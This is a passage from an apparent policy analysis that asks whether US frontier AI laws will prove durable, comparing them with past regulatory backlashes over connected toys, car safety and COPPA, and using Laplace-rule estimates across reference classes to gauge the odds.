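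The AI industry could also fight regulation at least as hard as advertisers fought the FTC's plan for children's television. AI now affects the savings of millions of people. According to Smith, a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares followed the midterm elections. A legislator who votes for a strict law may therefore have to answer to investors as well as lobbyists.

### Reasons to expect them to last

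Officials already have frontier AI laws they can enforce and extend, whereas Congress never passed such laws for connected toys. Officials extended COPPA in this way after public interest in children's websites had faded. California's effort to regulate frontier AI also recovered from a setback, while its smart speaker bill did not. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broad frontier AI bill, saying that it set strict standards based on a model's size and gave too little weight to where the model was used, according to Xinhua. He signed SB 53 a year later, and his 2026 order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

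The comparison with COPPA is imperfect because COPPA is a federal law, and Congress can override state laws. A law can also remain in force without having much effect, as California's television law has.

AI stays in the news for many reasons, including jobs, schools, electricity prices and the suicides of teenagers who used chatbots. Political interest in toys and speakers lasted for years even though each scandal was brief, and AI affects far more people. But this coverage may not help pass laws on frontier models, because legislators can respond to public worry about AI with a law on deepfakes or children's chatbots without addressing catastrophic risk.

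Some of the groups that campaigned against earlier products now campaign on AI. Fairplay opposed Hello Barbie and now opposes AI toys, and EPIC, which asked the FTC to act on Cayla, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Groups like these keep working when the public loses interest, as the small group behind COPPA did. But their experience is mostly with privacy and children, and they face much richer opponents than Genesis Toys. State attorneys general are powerful allies. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims from 29 states that it had designed its products to addict children, as reported in Newsday's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

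Several AI developers support some regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI backed California's two auditing laws, and OpenAI also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The toy industry's support helped pass the 2008 toy safety law, but toy makers had just recalled millions of products, and a technical standard was ready for Congress to adopt. AI companies are under less pressure to accept strict rules, and the laws they endorsed in September place no direct duty on them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed even these laws, arguing that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were ready.

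### Which past cases count?

A probability based on the share of earlier backlashes that produced lasting law would depend on which cases were counted. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

One of the ten backlashes compared earlier led to EU rules that are too recent to judge. If success means producing rules that are still in force and visibly enforced, only three of the other nine succeeded: those over car safety, lead in toys and children's online privacy (which led to COPPA). The table applies the same definition to four different selections of cases.

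| Cases counted | Number | Lasting, enforced rules | Simple share | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American backlashes over listening or connected devices | 4 | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| All nine backlashes | 9 | 3 | 33% | 36% |
| Backlashes that followed deaths (cars, lead in toys) | 2 | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Backlashes that had already produced a law | 6 | 3 | 50% | 50% |

The last column uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The four device cases had no successes, so their estimate is 1/6, or about 17 percent. The rule avoids treating something as impossible just because it did not happen in four cases, but it does not determine which row to use.

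Someone who thinks a frontier model resembles a smart speaker would therefore put the chance of a lasting law at about one in six, while someone who thinks it resembles a dangerous car would put it at three in four. If a law only has to remain on the books to count as a success, the simple share in the first row rises from 0 to 50 percent, because California's television and device security laws qualify.

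The fourth row is probably the most useful, because several states and the EU have already passed laws on frontier AI. All six earlier laws in that row are still in force, but officials visibly enforce only three. This suggests that a frontier law is more likely to go unenforced than to disappear. The sample is too small for much confidence, and it leaves out laws that failed early, such as the 1988 Medicare expansion and Colorado's first AI law.

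### Signs to watch

Several developments over the next few years would help to distinguish durable law from a passing response:

- California's attorney general or New York's new office brings a public case against a frontier developer. If neither has done so by 2030, these laws will look more like the television law than like COPPA.
- New York's office collects its fees and hires people who can evaluate an AI model, instead of only filing the reports it receives.
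- The Illinois audits start in 2028, and some of them find faults. A single delay would prove little, since the CPSC and the EU both postponed rules that later took effect.
- California's next governor supports a bill based on the November recommendations, and the mandatory standards survive the amendments.
- Congress passes a federal law that replaces state duties with equal or stronger ones. Preemption with weak duties, or none, would be the clearest sign of retreat.
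- Congress or a state turns the Accord's promises into legal duties. Otherwise, the test is whether a company keeps its outside auditor after an unfavorable report.
- Auditors build businesses around the new rules, and large customers start to demand audits in their contracts. Repeal would then cost somebody money, as it would with toy testing.
- Regulators continue to bring cases and update their rules during a year when AI risk is out of the headlines.
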